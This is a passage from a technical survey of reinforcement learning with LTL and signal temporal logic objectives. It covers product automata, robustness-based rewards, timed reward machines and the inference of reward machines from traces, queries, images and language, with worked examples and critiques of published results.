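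In *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, Shao and Kwiatkowska (2023) complain that earlier proofs mostly show that suitable parameters exist, or give needlessly strict bounds on them. They extend the product with a counter of accepting visits, derive tighter bounds, and explain how to choose the parameters from knowledge of the environment. They also use a model checker to compute, from the full model of the environment, the probability that each learned policy satisfies the specification. Shao's doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, still describes the earlier methods with guarantees as impractical because they need too many samples and leave their key parameters unclear.

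### A reward for every room

The patrol automaton gives one reward per round, when the robot reaches room B after room A. With ten rooms, the robot would have to visit all of them in a fixed order before its first reward. A generalised Büchi automaton instead has several accepting sets, here one for each room, and requires the robot to visit each set infinitely often. The robot can then visit the rooms in any order.

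*Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* (Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio, 2020) rewards the first visit to each accepting set in a round. One bit per set records whether the agent has visited it, and all bits return to 0 when the round is complete. In the patrol, reaching A earns a reward and changes the bits from (0, 0) to (1, 0). Returning to A before B earns nothing, and reaching B earns another reward and resets both bits. As in the coffee corridor, the agent must see these bits to know where to go next. The number of states can grow exponentially with the number of rooms, as it did for visiting ten rooms in any order.

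Oura and colleagues show that the method finds a satisfying policy if the discount factor is close enough to 1. However, they count a policy as satisfying the formula if its probability of success is above zero, a much weaker standard than maximizing that probability. More frequent rewards speed up learning but don't solve the problem with actions A and B.

Cai and colleagues, who also keep track of the unvisited sets, consider patrols that cannot be completed, for example because obstacles surround room B. Every policy then has probability 0 of satisfying the formula, so maximising that probability gives the agent no guidance. Their relaxed product lets the agent depart from the formula, with a penalty that depends on how far it departs. The agent first looks for a policy that meets the relaxed condition and then reduces the violations, so it can still patrol the rooms it can reach.

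### Average reward over a single lifetime

Most of these methods learn in episodes, although the task never ends. Kazemi and colleagues instead let the agent learn during one uninterrupted run and maximise its average reward per step. With a reward of 1 per accepting visit, Loop 1 averages 0.01 and Loop 2 averages 0 in the long run, so average reward ranks the loops correctly without a discount factor. But action A averages 0.5 and action B averages 0.9, so average reward alone still ranks the wrong action higher when one choice can lead to a permanent dead end.

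Kazemi and colleagues rule out dead ends by assuming that the environment is communicating, meaning the agent can get from any state to any other. They also restrict the formulas to absolute liveness properties, which remain true whatever happens before them. G F a and F G a qualify, as does "from some point on, patrol A and B and avoid C". The full patrol doesn't, because a single visit to room C violates it forever. In a communicating environment, the maximum probability of satisfying an absolute liveness formula is either 0 or 1.

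The product can contain dead ends even when the environment has none. For the task "eventually stay in A forever, or eventually stay out of A forever", the automaton commits to one option and can't switch. The method therefore adds an action that returns the automaton, but not the robot, to its initial state. Each reset gives a negative reward c so that the agent doesn't reset forever.

The learner uses differential Q-learning, which subtracts an estimate r̄ of the average reward at each step:

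δ = r − r̄ + max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),
Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ, r̄ ← r̄ + ηαδ,

where η is a positive constant and s is a state of the product. Kazemi and colleagues prove that this converges to a policy with the highest satisfaction probability if c is negative enough. How negative depends on how often a policy that keeps resetting does so, which the learner again doesn't know. In their tests, the method reliably found optimal policies in a single run, including in cases where earlier methods failed because the product was not communicating. When the researchers allowed episodes, its training time was competitive with that of the earlier methods.

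The method also extends to robots with a second goal, such as earning as much money as possible while satisfying the formula. The best policy may then need infinite memory. Suppose the robot earns money everywhere except in room A, which it must keep visiting. Any fixed interval between visits earns less than a longer one, so the robot's best plan is to visit less and less often without ever stopping.

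*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) covers all ω-regular objectives and does not assume that the environment is communicating. It first shows that rewards without memory are not enough. Suppose a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. Average reward ignores any finite stretch of time, so a car that visits once and then stays at home has the same average as one that never leaves. A reward machine gives the correct incentive if it tracks whether the car has visited never, once or more than once, and gives a reward of 1 per step in the "once" state.

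The paper proves that a suitable reward machine exists for every ω-regular objective, even if the transition probabilities are unknown. This qualifies the earlier point that reward machines can't express conditions on an entire infinite trace, because they can if the agent maximises average reward and the machine reads the environment's states and actions as well as the labels. The paper also gives a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems and converges to an optimal policy. Convergence is guaranteed only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent must learn.

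### Why no fixed number of samples is enough

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) explains why such a bound is missing. An objective is PAC-learnable ("probably approximately correct") if some algorithm can find, for any ε and δ above zero, a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples may depend only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. An LTL objective is PAC-learnable if and only if its formula is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always decides whether a trace satisfies it.

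The argument uses two environments. In both, the agent starts in state g and must eventually reach state h. In the first, action 1 leads to h with probability p, and action 2 leads to a dead end with probability p. Otherwise the agent stays in g. In the second, the actions swap roles. In either environment, always choosing the action that can lead to h succeeds with probability 1, while always choosing the other action never succeeds.

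Until the agent has seen a transition out of g, it can't tell the environments apart, and any choice is wrong in at least one of them half the time. The chance of seeing no such transition in N samples is at least (1 − p)ᴺ. The error probability can therefore be at most δ only if

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The learner doesn't know p, so no number of samples chosen in advance is guaranteed to be enough. Yang and colleagues extend the proof to every formula that isn't finitary by building pairs of environments in which satisfying the formula amounts to reaching h. For G ¬c, they can use the fact that c may still occur after any number of safe steps. They also ran several existing algorithms with p between 0.1 and 0.001, and the number of samples needed rose steeply as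 p fell.

This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because an event far in the future hardly affects the return. With γ = 0.99 and p at one in a million, even the right action has a value of only about 0.0001 if reaching h earns a reward of 1. Choosing the wrong action therefore barely lowers the discounted return, although in LTL it makes the difference between certain success and certain failure.

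Designers can also make the task finitary, for example by requiring the robot to visit both rooms every 100 steps for the next 10,000 steps without entering C. LTLf tasks with a fixed limit on episode length are finitary too. Designers can also use a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. If p is at least 0.001, the two environments above require only a bounded number of samples. Such a bound may be realistic for a robot's wheels slipping but is harder to justify for rare faults, which may be the main danger in a task such as "never enter room C". Some algorithms instead report how close to optimal their policy is after a given amount of training, but in the worst case they guarantee nothing.

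In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) give a general sufficient condition for PAC-learnability. For every ε > 0, there must be an H such that any two traces that agree on their first H steps have values within ε of each other. A discounted reward machine meets this condition. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, for example, everything after step 688 can change the return by at most 0.1. G F *a* doesn't meet it, because two traces can agree for a million steps, after which *a* keeps recurring forever in one and never occurs again in the other.

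Bozkurt and colleagues' objective also meets the condition once the designer has fixed the two discount factors. This is consistent with the negative result. The agent can learn a nearly optimal policy for the discounted objective from a limited number of samples, but that policy is right for the LTL formula only if the factors are close enough to 1, and how close they must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

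*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (2023) changes the logic itself by attaching discount factors to the temporal operators. Optimal policies can then require infinite memory, so the paper also examines a version in which every operator has the same factor. A designer using a discounted logic has to decide how much a delay matters, which ordinary LTL leaves out.

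## Rewards from how far a signal is from its limits

LTL can express that one event comes before another, but not that it comes within ten seconds, and its propositions are simply true or false. A controller for a machine that can overheat has to deal with deadlines and amounts. Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, uses inequalities over measured quantities instead of propositions and gives each temporal operator a time interval. The task "stay under 80 degrees for 5 seconds, then reach the goal within 10" becomes

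G_[0,5](T < 80) ∧ F_[5,15](d < 1),

where T is the temperature in degrees and d is the distance to the goal in metres. The agent has reached the goal when it is less than a metre away.

STL also defines a score called robustness, which is positive when a signal satisfies the formula and negative when the signal violates it. The size of the score gives the margin. A learner that uses this score as its reward can distinguish a near miss from a large violation.

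### Calculating robustness

*Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems for Real-Time Specifications* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual recursive definition, which starts with the inequalities and builds up to the full formula.

| Formula | Robustness at time t |
|---|---|
| f(s) > c | f(s_t) − c |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two robustness values |
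| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G_[a,b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| F_[a,b] φ | the largest robustness of φ from t + a to t + b |
| φ U_[a,b] ψ | the best choice of a time t′ from t + a to t + b, scored by the smaller of ψ's robustness at t′ and φ's lowest robustness before t′ |

A shorter version of the task, G_[0,2](T < 80) ∧ F_[2,4](d < 1), fits a signal with five steps.

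| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature T | 70 | 74 | 78 | 83 | 85 |
| Margin 80 − T | 10 | 6 | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| Distance d | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Margin 1 − d | −8 | −6 | −3 | −1 | 0.5 |

The "always" part covers steps 0 to 2, so its robustness is min(10, 6, 2) = 2. The overheating at steps 3 and 4 is outside this range and doesn't affect it. The "eventually" part covers steps 2 to 4, so its robustness is max(−3, −1, 0.5) = 0.5. The robustness of the whole formula is the smaller of the two, 0.5.

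### A window of history as the state

Robustness depends on the history, so it isn't a Markovian reward. In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) therefore made recent history part of the state. Their formulas have the form F_[0,T] φ or G_[0,T] φ, where φ looks only a short time ahead. If φ spans h time steps, the agent needs the last τ = h + 1 states to evaluate it. Each state of the resulting τ-MDP is a sequence of τ states of the original MDP.

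Q-learning adds rewards up, whereas "eventually" depends only on the best moment and "always" only on the worst. Aksaray and colleagues bridge the gap with exponentials. If ρ is the robustness of φ on the current window, the reward is

- e^(βρ) for F_[0,T] φ,
- −e^(−βρ) for G_[0,T] φ,

with β a positive constant. When β is large, one term dominates the sum. For values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and β = 10, the logarithm of the summed exponentials, divided by β, is 0.507, close to the true maximum of 0.5.

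Aksaray and colleagues conclude that the learned policy's expected robustness is within log(T − τ + 2)/β of the best possible. However, their proof treats maximising the expected value of a sum as equivalent to maximising the expected value of its logarithm, which is valid only when the outcome is certain. Suppose only one moment in each episode matters. Policy A always achieves robustness 0.5 there, while policy B achieves 0.6 half the time and −1 otherwise. With β = 50, the value in their experiments, B's expected reward for an "eventually" task is about 74 times A's, although its expected robustness is −0.2. Choosing B over A therefore loses 0.7 in expected robustness, while the bound for a seven-step task is only 0.04. For "always" tasks, the exponentials instead make the agent too cautious.

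The method still worked well in two small grids where moves went as intended 93 percent of the time. Aksaray and colleagues compared rewards based on robustness with rewards based only on whether the window satisfied φ.

| Task | Reward based on | Runs satisfying the formula | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a corner region within 7 steps | satisfaction | 99.9% | 0.523 |
| | robustness | 100% | 1.497 |
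| Visit A and B within every 2 steps, for 12 steps | satisfaction | 73.2% | 0.084 |
| | robustness | 93.6% | 0.422 |

They attribute the difference on the patrol to partial credit. A robot that nearly keeps to the schedule gets a better reward than one that ignores it, while under the satisfaction-based reward both get the same reward until one succeeds.

The main drawback is memory use, because an environment with m states can have up to m^τ histories. The patrol's 16 cells gave 676 feasible three-step histories, which is manageable, but the number for a 100-step deadline would not be. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) replaces the history with one flag per subformula. For "visit A within h steps", the flag is a countdown that restarts at each visit. On a patrol in a 36-cell grid, training with flags took 6, 18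 and 24 minutes for windows of 3, 5 and 6 states. Training on the τ-MDP took 21 and 290 minutes for the first two windows and ran out of memory on the third. The flags work only for formulas with limited nesting and without "until".

### One worst moment, and degrees against metres

Even with enough memory, robustness can be a poor guide. In the five-step example, the distance at step 4 determines the score of 0.5. Any temperatures below 79.5 during the first three steps give that same score, so the agent gets no extra reward for running cooler in those steps.

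The score also compares 2 degrees with 0.5 metres. If the designer measures distance in centimetres, the distance margin becomes 50 and the overall score becomes 2, the temperature margin. Changing the units can't turn success into failure, but it can change which requirement the agent tries to improve.

One of Tang and colleagues' test formulas has this problem. It requires a cart balancing a pole to stay within 0.5 of the centre, keep the pole's angle below 0.1 radians, and slow down regularly. The angle's margin can never exceed 0.1, so the cart's position cannot determine the score until the cart is more than 0.4 from the centre. Dividing each margin by a typical range would help, but the designer would then have to choose the ranges.

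"Always" causes another problem during an episode. Its score is the lowest margin so far, which can only stay the same or fall, so after a violation the score doesn't reflect any recovery. Tang and colleagues call this information masking.

### Reward machines with clocks

*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) translates the formula into a timed automaton, which has a clock as well as states. This avoids using the full history, and avoids using robustness as a reward. The automaton is "alternating", meaning that it can split into copies that must all succeed, so each deadline can have its own copy and clock.

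In one example, an agent must settle near position 4. From some point on, whenever it leaves the region between 3 and 5, it must return within 1 time unit. The machine keeps a list of clock values with weights that add up to 1 and show how much of the task is in each automaton state. Near the edge of the region, the machine counts the agent as partly inside and partly outside, so the reward still reflects the agent's distance from the edge. The full reward per step is 0.1.

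| Step | Position | Time since last step | No deadline running | Waiting to return | Returned in time | Too late | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

At step 1 the agent commits to staying near the target. This is a guess, like the jumps in a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton. At step 2 the agent is just inside the region, which counts as 60 percent inside. The other 40 percent is split evenly between the standing rule and a new copy with its clock at zero. At step 3 the agent is exactly on the edge, which starts another clock. By step 4 the first clock has reached 1.2, so the weight remaining on that copy fails, while the newer copy succeeds after 0.3.

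The agent sees this list along with the environment's state, which makes the reward Markovian. The paper proves that a policy with the maximum expected return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Lower returns are harder to interpret, because a single failed copy violates the formula, yet an agent that always fails a copy with a tenth of the weight can get a return of 0.9.

The experiments used five simulated control problems, ranging from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each, a position signal had to rise above 3, later fall below −3, and always stay between −6 and 6. A harder version also required the signal to return to the range −2 to 2 within 30 steps of each visit to either extreme. All the baselines used robustness as their reward. Some received the last 5, 50 or 500 signal values, and others used a recurrent network that could learn what to remember.

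Over 400,000 training steps and five runs, the reward machines quickly reached a satisfaction rate of 1 on the easier task. The baselines matched them only on Fetch, a robot-arm problem. Adding the deadline made the baselines much worse, while the reward machines stayed at or near the optimum. The paper gives these results as learning curves, without a table of final scores. The methods differed in both memory and reward, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. A version with all-or-nothing boundaries satisfied the formulas about as often but with smaller margins, which suggests that the high satisfaction rate comes mostly from the automaton. The list can still fill up when many deadlines run at once. The experiments capped it at 50 entries and counted any overflow as failure.

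*On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) keeps a hand-written reward machine and uses STL formulas to trigger its transitions. On a 12-by-12 grid where the agent fetches a key and opens a door, it earned an average reward of 0.98, compared with 0.20 for the same learner without the machine. The formulas add little here, so an ordinary machine with the labels "has key" and "door open" might have done as well.

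Gómez Ruiz and colleagues make more use of STL in their cart-pole task. The cart must visit a region on the left and then stay in one on the right, but some agents settled on the left, where they already earned a small reward at every step. The researchers added a formula that ends the episode if the cart spends 300 consecutive steps on the left, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with this formula reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some of the ten runs without it stalled at about 800.

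### A tube through time

Another way to avoid storing history is to plan in advance the region where the agent should be at each moment. Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026) do this in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*. They construct a "tube", a box or ball that moves and changes size over time, so that any trajectory staying inside it satisfies the formula. The agent needs only its current state and the time, and its reward depends on its distance from the tube's edge.

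The method learned to control a wheeled robot, a cart-pole and a simulated spacecraft within their force limits, with 15 minutes to an hour of training. But a tube commits the agent to one way of doing the task. The spacecraft may pass through either of two regions, but one must be chosen for the tube before training starts. For boxes, the reward also sums the margins in different dimensions, using weights chosen by the designer, so a good position can make up for a badly tilted pole. The cart briefly left its tube, which Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge could cause a collision in a safety-critical setting.

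### Rewarding the responsible moment

Tang and colleagues keep the history window but replace robustness with a score that responds to the current step, the "causation distance" introduced in *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023). It measures how far the current value is from making the current moment a cause of a violation. For the rule "always stay below 80 degrees", it is 80 minus the current temperature.

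| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 78 | 83 | 81 | 76 | 72 |
| Best robustness still possible | 2 | −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Causation distance | 2 | −3 | −1 | 4 | 8 |

Robustness stays at −3 after step 1, while the causation distance rises as the machine cools. For "eventually", missing the goal at the current step counts against the agent only if no other step in the window can still satisfy the requirement. Tang and colleagues also smooth the minimum and maximum with the same exponential approximation as Aksaray and colleagues.

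Adding up these scores changes the objective, though. Before smoothing and discounting, the signal in the table scores 10 in total even though it violates the rule, while a signal that satisfies the rule by staying at 79 degrees throughout scores only 5.

Tang and colleagues trained each method ten times on four simulated tasks and tested it on 100 random seeds. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Walker is a two-legged robot. Both must stay upright and keep reaching a minimum speed. In Reach-Avoid, a point robot must reach a goal within 40 steps without touching hazards. The table gives the percentage of episodes that satisfied the whole formula, followed by the percentage that satisfied its safety part.

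| Task | Causation | Smoothed robustness (Singh and Saha) | Smoothed robustness (log-sum-exp) | Plain robustness | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 43 / 85 | failed to train | failed to train | failed to train | 10 / 54 |
| Reach-Avoid | 0 / 42 | 0 / 37 | 0 / 33 | 0 / 23 | 0 / 45 |
| Hopper | 83 / 95 | 67 / 90 | 78 / 78 | 62 / 62 | 35 / 55 |
| Walker | 71 / 100 | 36 / 99.6 | failed to train | failed to train | 21 / 76 |

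No method satisfied the full Reach-Avoid formula because the robot started too far away to reach the goal in 40 steps. The causation reward did best on the other three tasks, but its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 35 percentage points on cart-pole. Part of the gain may come from extra history, because Tang and colleagues give the network a window of states, while they describe earlier STL methods as giving it a single state. On cart-pole, though, lengthening the window from 11 states to 31 cut full satisfaction from 43 to 15 percent.

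Tang and colleagues use "causation" in a narrow sense that they say lies outside the usual theory of causality. In the temperature example, their method finds that the reading at step 1 made the formula false, but not why the machine overheated or whether switching off a heater earlier would have prevented it. Answering those questions requires rules about the environment. In *Mining Causal Signal Temporal Logic Formulas for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Partovi Aria and Xu (2025) try to learn such rules as STL formulas, while keeping the τ-MDP and its exponential rewards.

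## Getting the automaton from experience or from language

Most of the learners described so far received their automaton from a designer. If nobody has written one, the learner can try to infer it from the rewards it collects. Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019), in *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced an algorithm called JIRP that does this while the agent learns its policy. The agent sees the labels and the reward at each step, but not the reward machine behind them. JIRP works like this:

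1. Start with a guess, such as a one-state machine that always outputs 0.
2. Run an episode of QRM with the guessed machine, and record the labels and the rewards that the environment gives.
3. If the guessed machine outputs the same rewards on those labels, keep it and go back to step 2.
4. If it doesn't, store the trace and its rewards as a counterexample. Find the smallest machine that outputs the right rewards on every stored trace.
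5. Reset the Q-values and go back to step 2 with the new machine.

### Three counterexamples

In a version of the coffee task without the plant, any visit to the office ends the episode, and the agent gets a reward of 1 if it has coffee and 0 if it doesn't.

| Labels | Rewards | Smallest machines that fit all traces so far |
|---|---|---|
| ∅, {coffee}, ∅, {office} | 0, 0, 0, 1 | One state: 1 at the office, 0 elsewhere |
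| ∅, {office} | 0, 0 | Two states: either "has had coffee" or "even number of empty steps" |
| ∅, ∅, {office} | 0, 0, 0 | Two states: "has had coffee" |

The first trace contradicts the machine that always outputs 0, but a machine with one state can still explain it. With this new machine, the agent learns to head straight for the office, which produces the second trace. Reaching the office gave a reward of 1 in the first trace and 0 in the second, so the machine needs two states.

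Two machines fit the traces so far. One changes state when the agent gets coffee. The other changes state at every empty step and outputs 1 at the office after an even number of empty steps. If JIRP picks the empty-step machine, the third trace contradicts it, because the agent reaches the office after two empty steps and gets no reward.

The traces still don't cover every case. None contains two coffees, so the machine might return to its first state at the second coffee, as if the agent had lost its cup. Only a later episode can correct this error.

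JIRP looks for the smallest machine because a large one can memorise its stored traces. A tree with a separate branch for each trace fits them all but predicts nothing useful about new ones. In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, a survey of methods for learning LTL formulas from examples, Neider and Roy (2025) point out that a formula can likewise always fit the examples by listing the differences between good and bad ones. If all the examples are good, small size isn't enough, because the smallest formula that fits them is "true".

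Finding the smallest machine that fits the traces is NP-complete, so it can take very long when there are many traces. JIRP can use a SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula, to check whether one state is enough, then two, and so on. A faster method builds a tree of all stored traces and merges its states as long as the result still fits the traces, but it may miss the smallest machine.

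### What the missing machine costs

Until the agent earns its first reward, a reward machine that always outputs 0 fits all of its experience. In the coffee corridor, an agent moving at random needs about 190 episodes to earn that reward. If it had the task's reward machine from the start, it could learn from replayed steps after about three episodes, when it first reached the office. Longer tasks make the wait for a first reward much longer. Rewards for subgoals would shorten the wait, but someone would have to provide them.

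The savings come once the agent has inferred the machine and can use it as memory and replay each step in all the machine's states. Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on three sets of tasks, with ten runs each. In one set, a car must reach a destination while stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stopping on priority roads.

| Tasks | JIRP converged within | Baselines |
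|---|---|---|
| Driving | 100,000 steps | near zero after 2 million steps |
| Office grid, 4 tasks | 150,000 steps | 60% of the best reward after 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft-like grid, 4 tasks | 400,000 steps | 50% of the best reward after 600,000 steps |

One baseline was Q-learning with an extra bit for each label, recording whether the label had ever occurred. These bits don't record whether the car has already stopped at the current intersection, so this baseline was bound to struggle. The other was a hierarchical learner with neural networks. Neither was given the correct machine, so the comparison shows that an inferred machine works better than poorer memory, but doesn't measure how much better a learner would do if given the correct machine.

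Xu and colleagues also prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy in the limit if it always finds the smallest machine and episodes have at least 2^(m+1) (n + 1) − 1 steps, where m is the number of environment states and n is the number of machine states. For the 21-cell corridor and a two-state machine, that is about 12.6 million steps per episode. The experiments used 100 to 1,000 steps and the faster merging method, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. JIRP also assumes that labels are correct, which *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) relaxes.

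*Learning Reward Machines for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* instead uses inferred machines to help an agent remember what it has observed when it can't see the full state of the environment.

### Machines that no trace can tell apart

Suppose the corridor's coffee machine is in cell 15, between the start in cell 10 and the office in cell 20, so every agent that reaches the office passes the coffee on the way. The smallest reward machine that fits the observed episodes has one state and outputs 1 at the office, and every later episode will fit it too. The agent behaves perfectly with this reward machine, but if a designer reuses it in a building where the office has a second entrance, it will reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

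More data can't ensure that JIRP learns the intended reward machine. Its guarantee covers only attainable traces, the ones that the environment can produce, and any two machines that agree on all of these are equally good answers. In the driving task, a typical run ended with a machine that differed from the intended one but agreed with it on every attainable trace.

This limits how far reusing an inferred machine on other maps can make up for the effort of inferring it. In *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022) try to make the learned automaton less dependent on the environment. They treat the automaton's state as a hidden variable, estimate the whole product MDP from the agent's episodes, extract an automaton from it, and then remove what they call environmental bias. If the map changes, the agent needs to update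 only the affected part of the model. But no such processing can recover the coffee requirement in the corridor example above, because nothing in the data depends on it.

### Asking about particular traces

JIRP infers reward machines passively, from whatever counterexamples it encounters during exploration, whereas an active learner chooses its questions. In Dana Angluin's L*, the classic active algorithm, the learner can ask a teacher whether a given sequence belongs to the target language (a membership query) or whether the current automaton is correct (an equivalence query). If the automaton is wrong, the teacher supplies a counterexample.

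*Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) replaces the teacher with the agent's own experience. To answer a membership query, the agent trains on a temporary machine that gives a reward of 1 for each successive label in the sequence, until it produces the sequence or sees a reward that contradicts it. After 500 failed episodes, the algorithm assumes the answer is no, and corrects this if the sequence appears later. To answer an equivalence query, the agent trains with the current machine until it finds a counterexample.

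On the first two of three office tasks, this method converged in about 0.2 and 1.8 million steps, while JIRP hadn't converged when training ended at 1 and 2 million steps. On the third, it took 4.0 million steps and JIRP took 4.5 million. The paper reports that its method was at worst 88.8 percent faster than any baseline, but the figures for the third task show a saving of only about 11 percent. Some questions also waste time. In the original corridor, the agent could spend 500 episodes trying to reach the office one step after the coffee machine, even though the two are 20 cells apart.

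A person can answer such questions without any exploration. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) ask a user whether particular traces are acceptable. The user can also give hints by answering questions in plain language about what the task requires. Their learner keeps a list of all LTLf formulas up to a certain size that fit the answers so far. It picks two, finds a trace that satisfies one but not the other, and asks the user about that trace, so either answer eliminates at least one formula.

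In their example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. The learner's current formula, G(pickup → F X deliver), requires only that some delivery follow each pickup. The learner asks about the trace {pickup}, {pickup}, {deliver}, which satisfies this formula, and discards the formula when the user rejects the trace. The learner found the right formula after 16 questions with a hint from the user that deliveries must follow pickups, and after 20 without it.

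Roy and Huang tested 36 target formulas with a simulated user who always judged traces correctly, although some runs included wrong hints. Without hints, the learner always identified the target when it compared all the remaining candidates, even when there were as many as 5.1 million. After ten initial traces, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when it could ask about any trace, and 2.5 when it could ask only about traces that were possible in a given environment. The second number is lower partly because the learner no longer has to separate formulas that differ only on impossible traces. The learner also knew the size of the target formula to within one symbol, which a real user probably couldn't tell it.

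### Learning the labels as well

All these methods need labels. In *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026) infer the machine from an expert's behaviour, without labels or rewards. In the coffee corridor, an expert in cell 10 goes left at the start but goes right when it returns from cell 0. The machine must therefore be in different states after these two histories. A SAT solver looks for a labelling function and a set of machine transitions that satisfy all such constraints.

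Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S|u² contain all the relevant constraints, where |S| is the number of environment states and u is an upper bound on the number of machine states. For a robot patrolling four rooms in a 4-by-4 grid, with a four-state machine, that length is 256. In practice, histories of length 9 were enough to recover the rooms and the patrol order, but not the rooms' names.

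Even at length 9, 414 million pairs of histories had to lead to different machine states. An active version looks for pairs that about half of the remaining candidate machines would separate. It kept only 292,000 pairs and took about one hour instead of two. The method saves exploration only if an expert can already do the task, and it assumes that the learner knows the environment's transitions and the expert's exact action probabilities after every history it considers.

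Dewidar and Umili (2025), in *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, learn from images and rewards without an expert. They replace the machine's definite state with a list q of probabilities, one for each machine state, and update it with

p = softmax(g(s) / τ), q′ = Σⱼ pⱼ (q Tⱼ), r = q′R.

Here g is a neural network that scores each possible symbol for the current observation s, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities p. The matrix Tⱼ contains the transition probabilities for symbol j, and R gives the probability of each reward value in each machine state. As the constant τ approaches zero, the probabilities approach 0 or 1 and the model approaches an ordinary machine.

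For example, suppose the machine is certainly in its first state, so q = (1, 0), and the network assigns a 90 percent probability to the image showing coffee. If coffee leads to the second state and anything else leaves the state unchanged, q′ is (0.1, 0.9). Because every operation is smooth, training can adjust g, T and R together to bring the predicted rewards closer to the observed ones. The policy receives q′ along with the image.

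In small navigation tasks, with five runs each, this method generally earned more reward than a recurrent network. The gap was largest on tasks with objects to avoid, which Dewidar and Umili attribute to the frequent, immediate penalties. Giving the machine 30 states instead of 5 made little difference. However, Dewidar and Umili set the number of symbols to the true number, and they measured success by training reward, which doesn't show whether the learned automata match the tasks. A person reading a learned automaton would also have to work out what labels like "symbol 3" mean.

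### From instructions and images

If a person can describe the task, the agent doesn't have to discover it. In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, Li and colleagues supply the reward machine. The agent learns from labelled trajectories to detect which propositions are true and to estimate how close it is to making each one true or false. It combines these estimates into a shaping reward for any reward machine, using the smaller value for "and" and the larger for "or".

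In an image-based grid, the agent had to visit six coloured shapes in a required colour order. It averaged a return of 0.94 out of 1 with shaping and zero without it. On the simulated robot, it learned to pick up three boxes in order, although no trajectory in its data involved more than one box. It was less reliable at finding and lifting a green box that might be in a closed drawer, averaging a return of 0.61. Methods that learned whole tasks from the same data scored zero on all three robot tasks.

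The rule for "and" can mislead the agent. When the agent is next to a red circle and a blue triangle, it is close to something red and to a triangle, so the estimate for "red triangle" is high even if the only red triangle is across the map.

*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) starts from task descriptions in ordinary English. A language model lists the propositions the tasks need and writes a reward machine for each task. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, then labels what the agent sees. In 120 attempts on 12 tasks, 114 of the generated machines agreed with an expert's on every trace. The other six were malformed, so the language model never wrote a valid machine for the wrong task. When the language model was given the expert's propositions, all 120 machines were correct.

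The commands in this test were short and precise, such as "Open both the drawer and the window." A looser instruction may have no single correct translation. In the coffee task, for example, the ban on touching the plant may or may not still apply after the coffee is delivered.

Parac and colleagues trained the policies with the expert's machines, so the success rates below reflect labelling errors but not translation errors. The baselines had no machine. One imitated the training data, and two used the vision-language model to judge the whole task.

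| Task | Best baseline | RM-VLM | RM-VLM with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: six objects in colour order | 0% | 98% | 99% |
| Grid: red, blue, then green, avoiding triangles | 15% | 95% | 95% |
| Robot: open drawer and window | 73% | 98% | 98% |
| Robot: close drawer and window, then lock both | 10% | 53% | 97% |
| 3D world: six objects in colour order | 25% | 74% | 74% |
| 3D world: three balls in order, avoiding boxes | 18% | 56% | 58% |

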